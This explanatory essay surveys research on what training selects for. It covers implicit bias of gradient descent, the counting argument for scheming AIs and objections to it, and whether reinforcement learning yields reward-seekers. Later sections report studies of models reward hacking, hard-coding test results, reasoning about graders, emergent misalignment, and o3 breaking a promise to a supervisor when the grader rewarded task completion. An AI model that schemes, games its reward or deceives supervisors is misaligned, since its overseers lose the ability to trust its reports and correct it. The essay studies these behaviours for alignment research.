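As the starting values in the squared version shrink towards zero, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum w₁ + w₂ of any solution without negative numbers. It is also sparse, meaning some of its parameters are zero. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study the same effect with any number of parameters and layers. Earlier proofs mostly assumed infinitely small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut show that training with real steps, including steps computed from random batches, still converges, and that it reaches the solution infinitely small steps would have reached from a slightly different starting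 point. The difference between the two starting points vanishes as the steps shrink.

A bias towards sparse solutions helps when only a few inputs matter and hurts when many inputs each matter a little. We cannot tell from the training example which is the case here.

### Classifiers that keep changing after the last mistake

In classification, many directions of the weight vector can score equally well. A linear classifier with weight vector w puts an input x in one of two classes according to the sign of w·x. Its margin on an example is w·x, with the sign reversed for examples of the second class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The exponential loss is the average of e^(−margin) over the training examples. Once w classifies every example correctly, making w longer lowers the loss toward zero, whichever separating direction w points in.

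Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent nevertheless turns w towards the max-margin direction, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. This happens because each example affects the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the farther one has 37% of the nearer one's weight. When w has grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 20 and the farther example has less than 0.005% of the nearer one's weight, so the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the updates.

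Gradient descent turns w toward the max-margin direction very slowly. Bao (2026) recounts in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that the loss falls roughly as 1/t after t updates, but the misalignment (one minus the cosine between w and the max-margin direction) falls only as about 1/(log t)². Cutting the misalignment to a quarter requires doubling log t, which means squaring t. If one such cut takes training from a thousand updates to a million, the next takes it to a trillion.

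In simulations, though, w points roughly the right way much sooner. Bao proves that rough alignment takes far fewer updates than the slow rate suggests, but the guarantee is modest. If inputs have length at most one and the largest possible margin for a w of length one is γ, the guarantee covers cosines between w and the max-margin direction up to about √γ. With γ = 0.04, that is a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of 78 degrees, while an older guarantee reached a cosine of only 0.04. The max-margin theorem correctly gives the direction that w approaches, but a run of ordinary length stops well before w reaches it, so the stopping time affects the classifier that developers use.

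The update rule also affects which solution training finds. Other optimisers, including the widely used Adam, typically approach a max-margin direction too, but the margin is defined using a different measure of distance.

### Sampling networks without training them

These results explain good solutions by how gradient descent moves. A rival explanation is that good solutions are more common than bad ones. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If the functions that generalise (work on new inputs) fill most of the space of settings that fit the data, almost any fitting method would find one. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues named this the volume hypothesis. They tested it with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws random parameters until a network classifies every training example correctly.

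In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which is gradient descent on random batches) with random sampling of a network's parameters. They treated a network's labels for a set of test inputs as its function, trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often random sampling would produce the same functions. The two frequencies matched well for several architectures and optimisers, even though the sampling probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They concluded that the bias toward certain functions comes mainly from the map from parameters to functions, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. But their estimates of the sampling frequencies relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely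 wide networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, sampled real networks and found a flaw in the earlier guess-and-check comparison. They fitted 2,000 small image networks to 16 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With the starting parameters that Chiang and colleagues used, SGD classified 83.6% of new pictures correctly and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting parameters, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed at 82.8%. The original starting parameters were so large that the loss was tiny as soon as the network got every training picture right. The gradients then almost vanished, and training stopped with the boundary between the digits too close to the training pictures.

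They also found that wider networks generalised better after SGD but not after sampling, which is good evidence that the optimiser itself contributes to generalisation. Deeper networks did worse under both, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

Guess and check is practical only for tiny datasets. Random guesses match 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, handled 600 images in ten classes by estimating the number of networks at each accuracy instead of drawing networks at random until one fit. Their method takes a random walk through parameter settings and makes moves to frequently visited accuracy levels less likely. The correction needed to even out the visits shows how many networks each level contains. They used networks whose parameters are all +1 or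 −1, and the longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives results for their basic network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The last column is the error rate of sampling divided by that of gradient descent, calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical sampled network | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
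| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in accuracy generally shrinks with more data. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical sampled networks often did as well as carefully trained ones, or better. This is only half convincing, because the accuracy gap between any two methods shrinks as both approach 100%. Measured by relative error rates, the advantage of gradient descent grew with more data on MNIST, and also for the deeper and wider networks between 30 and 600 images. On Fashion-MNIST the advantage shrank by either measure.

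### Theorems on both sides

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule can generalise. It picks parameters uniformly at random from all those within a fixed range that fit the data. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, and a smaller network of width w and depth d would explain the data. With n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about

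w · d · W · D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million parameters. Roughly, the large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, and these outnumber the settings that fit the training data and fail elsewhere.

The bound still gets worse as the width W increases, and it assumes that a small network can explain the data. In a version of the theorem that allows a share ε of wrong labels, the bound becomes about W · ε, so at width 1,000 it guarantees nothing once more than one label in a thousand is wrong.

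Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that sampling can also fail completely. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries, with no other information. The true table is simple; for instance, every row may be a multiple of one row. The model is a product of matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. Guess and check draws random models until one fits the measurements. As the matrices get wider, it becomes no better than drawing a single random model and ignoring the data, because a very wide random product behaves like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured part gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds the true table in the simplest case, a product of two matrices.

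Depth has the opposite effect. A long product of random matrices is nearly always close to a table whose rows are multiples of one row, so sampled solutions become almost perfect when the true table has that form. Depth would presumably not help with other kinds of table. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found a similar effect of depth in a small network that separated two spirals. Typical networks with no training errors did very well on new points, and deeper ones did better.

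Researchers can also estimate a trained network's own volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the network in random directions, record how far they can go before its outputs change noticeably, and convert the distances into a volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Overfitted networks, which fit the training data but do badly on new data, occupied smaller regions than those that generalised. The volume hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show that training found the better networks because of their volume. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training finds each low-loss network with a probability exactly proportional to its volume.

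Networks found by sampling and by training may be equally accurate but still differ in ways that test accuracy doesn't reveal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports such a difference in networks that had learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. After the networks had also memorised new, noisy data, the sampled ones kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, fell to about 75%.

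Much of the bias therefore comes from the architecture. The optimiser also contributes, by an amount that depends on the network's width, its starting parameters and the amount of data. None of these comparisons involved a large language model, so they don't measure how much the architecture and the optimiser each contribute in the systems that most concern AI alignment.

### The counting argument for scheming

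One prominent alignment argument is about exactly this kind of tie. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer and an honest model could earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't rule out either. Joe Carlsmith sets out the counting argument for expecting schemers in the report *Scheming AIs*:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want coins, something that almost always comes with coins, or the reward itself.
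2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well as a means to power.
3. More schemers than non-schemers therefore score highly.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The claim that many goals lead to scheming depends on scheming being a good strategy for pursuing them, which Carlsmith states as an assumption. If training would change the model's goal anyway, behaving well now would not protect that goal. Claiming that more goals lead to scheming than don't also requires a way of measuring sets of goals, because there are infinitely many possible goals, and the argument does not supply one.

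Carlsmith doubts the last step most. It holds if training is equally likely to pick any individual model that scores highly, but training may favour one class of models as a whole. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows which food he prefers, the number of restaurants is weak evidence of where he ate.

Carlsmith calculates that if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each update could at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred updates would be enough to overcome the difference. A large training run may have more than a million. But an update changes the ratio only if it removes schemers faster than non-schemers. When both behave identically in training, the halving has to come from something else, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires reducing performance. A huge ratio therefore need not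 be decisive, but the calculation doesn't establish whether training pushes against schemers at all.

For these reasons, Carlsmith relies on a weaker "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them.

### The same argument for overfitting

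Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, a co-author of the volume estimates above, object in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs.

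Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

A function drawn at random from these would get about one unseen problem in 19,999 right, yet real networks do learn to add. Training can also find bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data, and got networks with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where chance was 50%. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

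Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, treating every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely would wrongly predict that it rarely lands flat on a face.

This objection defeats any argument that goes straight from "more functions" to "more likely". Defenders of the counting argument reply that they meant to count algorithms, not functions, for example by reading random strings of bits as programs. A program of k bits accounts for a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all long strings, so one that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as common. Storing the answers to the 992 training problems takes about 14,000 bits, while a general procedure for addition can be much shorter. Counted this way, learning to add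 is far more likely than memorising, and the parody no longer works.

The claim that schemers can have many goals was about how many kinds of schemer there are. The reply counts algorithms or parameters instead, so it needs evidence that schemers have shorter programs, or fill more of the parameter space, than honest models do. A schemer might save bits by having a simpler goal but use them to work out when to behave. Nobody knows whether it would need more or fewer bits overall, and neural networks are not random programs in any case. The sampling experiments suggest that counting parameters can be a fair guide to whether small networks generalise, but they have not measured whether a model schemes.

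Another problem with counting solutions from scratch is that developers usually train a language model on text before shaping its conduct, so the second stage starts from one particular network. As with the equation above, the solution training finds may depend mostly on which solutions are near that network.

Belrose and Pope apply their parody to the hazy argument too. There are many ways to overfit, so overfitting would have deserved substantial weight, yet it turned out to be rare. This objection is less damaging here, because giving overfitting that weight was reasonable until tests on new data showed otherwise. Similar tests are much less informative about scheming, because a schemer would try to pass them. The hazy argument is still a reason to investigate scheming, but no probability of scheming follows from it.

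They also doubt that a trained network has a separate goal that one could swap without changing its abilities. They see a goal as a summary of behaviour, and think networks behave well on new inputs because deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want".

### A narrow and a general solution to the same data

A fine-tuned language model provides a counterexample to the broad form of that last claim. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

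At least two solutions fit such data: a narrow one, in which the model behaves badly only on the topic of the training examples, and a general one, in which it behaves badly everywhere. The narrow solution seems the more natural guess, and experts surveyed before the result was public failed to predict the general one.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in models trained on bad medical advice. Ordinary training led to the general solution. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other topics. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, so the network could represent the narrow solution even though ordinary training didn't find it.

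Comparing the two solutions suggests why training finds the general one. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data for a change of the same size to the model, and random disturbances damaged it less. Without the penalty, further training from the narrow solution moved the model back to the general one.

So the solutions did not score quite equally. Carlsmith distinguishes properties that matter because they help a model score highly from "extra criteria" that matter even when scores are equal, but the two are hard to separate here. A solution that fits the data with a smaller change has a lower loss at every stage of a finite training run, even if the other could reach the same loss with a larger change. The example with w₁ and w₂ shows the simplest form of this preference for small changes, since gradient descent stops at the solution nearest its start. The general solution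 is probably close to the original model because that model had already learned from its training text what harmful behaviour looks like across many topics.

Training found the general solution even though there are many restricted solutions for each general one. A model could, for example, confine its bad advice to medicine, to medicine and law, or to medicine on weekdays. Counting possible behaviours would therefore have been a poor way to predict the result. The result also does not support the expectation that training will find whatever developers would call natural, because they wanted neither solution outside the experiment.

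Researchers could use a similar comparison to study the bias towards or against scheming. They could build a schemer and an honest model that behave the same way in training, compare how large a change each requires, and continue training both to see whether either turns into the other. The result would be hard to recognise because, although researchers can tell narrow from general misalignment by asking about something other than medicine, a schemer may answer every such question as an honest model would.

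## Does training on a reward produce a system that seeks the reward?

A reward-seeker is a model that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. One argument for expecting reinforcement learning to produce reward-seekers goes like this:

1. A capable model that does whatever brings the most reward will score at least as well as any other model.
2. Training finds a model with the highest possible score.
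3. Training therefore produces a reward-seeker.

A model that seeks reward would score well in training if it can work out what earns reward. But a model may never try the best-scoring behaviour during training. Even if it does, a model with quite different motives may behave the same way during training and get the same score.

### What a reward does to a model

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people who reason this way misunderstand what a reward does. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, a model in situation s takes an action a, gets a reward R, and changes its parameters by the rule

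θ ← θ + η(R − b) · ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model gave the action, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The action becomes more likely in similar situations if R is above the baseline and less likely if R is below it. The reward only sets the direction and size of the step, so a model can learn to score well without representing the reward.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the rewards strengthen habits such as reaching for rubbish when it comes into view. Turner sees no more reason to expect this robot to pursue reward than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to pursue blue walls. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin.

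*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Turner compares training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but did not make that their goal. These cases show that selecting for something need not produce a system that pursues it, though they don't show how often it will.

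Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew the claim in November 2022 as not true in general. A gradient strengthens any parameter that would have made the rewarded action more likely, including parameters that contributed nothing to it at the time. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward even if they aren't already guiding the model's actions, although it is probably easier to strengthen an existing habit.

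Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that a model that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. For example, if a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good work, a model that always does good work scores 95%, while one that anticipates the grader's mistakes can score 100%. Gradient descent should then favour the second model.

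Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that reward and task completion may coincide almost perfectly early in training. By the time the model can get reward without completing the task, it may already care about the task and understand its training well enough to avoid experiences that would change its goals. This is plausible if the model can get undeserved reward only by doing something dramatic, such as seizing control of the reward system. As Lukas Finnveden pointed out, it is much less plausible if the grader makes small mistakes everywhere, because the model cannot avoid them all.

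### Systems that plan

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which a system learns what to do without a built-in procedure for predicting the results of its actions. By contrast, AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for chess and Go, searches through possible continuations before each move and favours those with the best predicted result. The result of the game is also its reward, so its search targets reward by design. But AlphaZero can only consider moves in the game, so it could not plan to overwrite the computer memory that holds its score. A system can therefore maximise predicted reward without being what Turner calls a reward optimiser, an agent that would reliably choose the reward over completing the task if it could have only one.

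The limit to model-free methods also excludes less than it seems to, because such a method can train a network that adapts to rewards by itself. For example, a network might have to press one of two buttons, with a reward only for the left one. A network without memory learns to press left, and keeps pressing left if the reward moves to the right button after training ends. If the network instead has a memory of its past rewards, and the rewarded button changes from time to time during training, it will switch buttons after a few failures even when its parameters are frozen. The update rule is the same in both cases, but the second network's behaviour after training depends on the rewards it observes. Language models that see their test results while they work are in a similar position, so the update rule alone is not enough to rule out reward-seeking.

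### Behaviour that training never tries

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, but they typically require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner notes that an agent in the real world could not do this, because some actions would kill it. A language model cannot try every possible text either.

Suppose an exploit, a way to get the full reward without doing the task, has a probability of one in a million in each training episode. Over 100,000 independent episodes, the chance that the model finds it at least once is

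1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So in about nine runs out of ten, the exploit never earns a reward. Until the model tries the exploit, no update can reinforce it for its reward, however large that reward would be.

A more capable model may understand the tests better and think of the exploit more often. This changes the number quickly:

| Chance per episode | Expected discoveries in 100,000 episodes | Chance of at least one |
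|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The chance per episode also changes during training. If small tricks earn rewards, the model may become more likely to try larger ones. A model that deliberately looks for the grading script no longer depends on luck. A safety argument based on the top row of the table could therefore fail for the next model, even if the tasks and rewards stayed the same.

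Finding an exploit once is not the same as learning it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, published in July 2026, describes a model that can do a task honestly for an average reward of 0.8 or cheat for a reward of 1. The average update to each action's parameter is

(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward)

While cheating is rare, its probability p grows at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model seldom tries cheating, and the other because a small change in its parameter adds little to a tiny probability. The time until cheating becomes common is therefore roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability, so an exploit that starts out 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to learn. With unlimited training, the model always ends up cheating under these assumptions, but a real run may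 end long before then.

Capability also affects the second factor in the formula. If the average reward for honest attempts rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the advantage of cheating falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Better models may therefore cheat less on tasks they have mastered and more on tasks they can't yet do. GRPO sharpens this contrast by rescaling rewards within each group. If one solution in a group of 16 gets a reward of 1 by cheating and the others get 0, its rescaled advantage is about 3.9, while each of the others has about −0.26.

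In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a controlled test in which the damage from an exploit depended on how common it was at the start of training and how much advantage it gave. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader designed to accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

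The reward a model can reach is often not the one its developers care about. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training on a reward, describes a model that gets some reward for correct answers and some for putting an answer in a box. If the problems are too hard, the model learns to box its answers perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero.

### Different motives with the same score

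*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, is a framework for deciding which motives training favours. Imagine a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. The framework arranges the consequences of its actions in a causal graph, which in simplified form is

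actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

Influence in deployment means that the pattern of thought behind the actions still shapes the model's behaviour once people are using it. To find out how strongly training selects for a motive, one asks what a model with that motive would do, and then follows the arrows to see how much this increases the motive's own influence. Three kinds of motive can do as well as possible:

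- Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment itself, or something just before it in the chain. Reward-seekers belong to this group.
- Schemers pursue something later in the chain, such as long-term power, and want influence in deployment as a means to it.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives that together earn the full reward, such as passing tests in coding tasks and sounding agreeable in conversation.

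Training also strengthens some motives only under certain conditions. Suppose the model wants a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If the easiest way to get one is to pass the tests, training strengthens this motive. If it is easier to edit the log file directly, the model can raise the number without raising the reward used in training, so training does not strengthen the motive.

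A model with the motive that developers intended usually earns less than the maximum reward. For example, whenever a test is wrong, a model that wants to write correct code loses reward that a model that wants to pass tests would get. Developers can narrow this gap by fixing the tests, or by telling the model during training that they want it to pass the tests.

Mallen and Shlegeris treat selection as one of two factors. The other is how likely each motive was before selection, which they compare to a Bayesian prior. Pretraining on text makes some motives more likely than others. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which would favour reward-seekers and schemers. Speed favours habits, because the model can act on them without reasoning about reward. Counting arguments, which the previous section examined, favour schemers.

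In Geodesic's model, the starting probabilities matter even more than the Bayesian comparison suggests. If two motives lead to identical actions, Bayesian updating would leave their odds unchanged, because the evidence is the same for both. But under policy-gradient training, the motive that starts out more common also gets larger updates, so its lead keeps growing. Geodesic simulated runs that started with different mixtures of one aligned and one misaligned motive. The runs looked the same on the training task, but only the run in which the aligned motive started out more common behaved well in new situations.

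Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to reach the best possible score. They write that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. They give no measurements for this claim, but the exploration arithmetic makes it plausible for rare exploits. They also describe a case that their graph cannot represent, in which a model tries an obvious exploit early in training, is caught and penalised several times, and then never tries a subtler version that would have worked. They say their framework will not help much in predicting motives if training often depends on its own history in this way.

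Mallen has since clarified that the framework also leaves out a model's own reflection on its goals, which might be the main influence on them. Mallen also stresses that motives matter even when they produce the same behaviour in training. A model that cheats out of habit probably won't invent a new way to take control of its reward, while a capable reward-seeker might.

Fitness-seekers can have goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, distinguishes a reward-seeker, which wants reward for the whole episode, from an influence-seeker, which wants to be deployed. To tell them apart, developers could offer a model complete control of its own reward on an isolated computer. The reward-seeker would be tempted to set the reward to its maximum, and the influence-seeker would refuse because misbehaving might prevent its deployment. If developers select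 against models that accept the offer, they may be left with influence-seekers, which are harder to detect.

### Could varied training favour reward-seeking?

A habit that works in one task may be useless in the next, whereas asking what the grader wants can help almost anywhere. *Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, turns this into a small mathematical model. In each training environment, the model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on local habits. If the reward-seeking attempts earn s on average and the others earn l, the expected reward is

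ps + (1 − p)l

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as it earns more reward on average than local habits do. But both improve with practice, and the local habits get most of the practice when reward-seeking is rare. If the habits become good enough before reward-seeking has become much more common, reward-seeking has little or no advantage left and stays rare.

The outcome changes when the model trains in many environments and lessons carry over between them. Suppose that half of any increase in reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others, but local habits do not carry over at all. With 1,000 identical environments, reward-seeking gets about 1 + 999 × 0.5 ≈ 500 times the push it would get in one, and each local habit gets no extra push. Reward-seeking can then become dominant even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more environments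 this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

One testable prediction is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. But general skills such as arithmetic also carry over, and a model could learn to read instructions carefully instead of thinking about graders. *Physics of RL* presents its equations as a starting point and proposes measuring the relevant quantities in small experiments with language models, because nobody could separate them in an existing large training run.

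### Rewards with no information in them

If a coin toss decides every reward, all models have the same expected reward, so every setting of the parameters is a global optimum and the average REINFORCE update is zero. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

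One explanation is that the update rule favours what the model already tends to do. Many training programs use clipping, which stops rewarding further change once the probability of a word has moved by, say, 20%. For a word with a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.008 and 0.012. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restricts only decreases. Random rewards can therefore make likely words still more likely. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to reason in the style of computer code, and strengthening that tendency may have improved its answers.

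Later work disputes how much this explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is (its entropy). Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

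*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on a Llama model or harmed it. A version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions improved only marginally. The original Qwen model did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, so its accuracy before training probably understated its ability, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the format.

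*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of training depends on the starting model and the input, even when the answers and rewards are held fixed or carry no useful information. Two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. In another experiment, the questions were strings of random symbols, and training had a different effect when they came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

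The cause of the gains is still unsettled, but the models cannot have improved by pursuing the reward, because nothing they did could affect it. A rise in test scores after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned what the reward was meant to teach.

### Models that learn to cheat

Language models often get high rewards in ways their developers did not want, which people call reward hacking. For example, a coding model may write the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. Many readers took reward hacking as evidence against Turner's claim.

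Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as hard-coding the expected test results. In reward optimisation, the model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for instance by changing the program that computes the reward. Turner's claim was only about reward optimisation, and Turner regards nearly all the cheating seen so far as specification gaming.

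The distinction is sound, because a model can learn to cheat by leaving an answer blank without any idea of why that is rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model graded answers to maths problems and sometimes accepted empty ones. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

Turner conceded that the 2022 argument assumed a system would learn about rewards only after it had formed other goals. A language model has already read about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI systems before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

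Prior exposure to cheating may also affect what models learn. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. With so few models, the difference between two in six and two in eight is too small to show that the examples made cheating more common, though they may have made it worse.

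In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned reward hacks in the company's training environments. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that learning to cheat openly can increase misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. This increase was smaller when the training prompts permitted the cheating, a method called inoculation prompting. Training still rewarded the same hacks, but they no longer went against the instructions. So what a model learns from a reward also depends on how the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour.

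OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) ran some of the Anthropic study's evaluations on an o3 model that had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but not yet through safety training. It found none of the misaligned answers or reasoning that the evaluations test for. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic study, because successful reward hacking was very rare throughout the part of o3's training that the paper examined.

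### Models that reason about their graders

The same OpenAI researchers studied how often the model reasoned about how a task might be graded or monitored, which they call metagaming. During o3's capabilities training, metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model explicitly said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In some tests, the model reasoned more about graders even though its reasoning did not get longer, so the increase was not just a result of its writing more.

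*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested what a model does when a hint about the reward conflicts with a direct instruction. As capabilities training went on, the model followed the hint more often.

Reasoning about a grader does not prove that a model is acting on the grader's wishes. It may think about the grader and then do something else, or please the grader without mentioning it. A reward-seeker and a model that wants to help the user will also behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed:

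1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. Write a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often they choose each behaviour.

The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not what AI systems do, so that the model can't copy an example. They name two opposed authorities because a model that learned only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too.

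The researchers applied this to four stages of o3's capabilities training, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities. If later versions had simply become better at learning from documents, those results should have changed as well.

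In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without that tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
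|---|---|---|
| Early in capabilities training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capabilities training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so it may have already expected graders to reward finished tasks. The grader's preference changed its honesty by 78 percentage points, almost five times as much as in the early version.

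The same method links cheating with reward-seeking. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. In a test of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original model and only 15 in a cheating version, so learning to cheat does not always produce strong reward-seeking.

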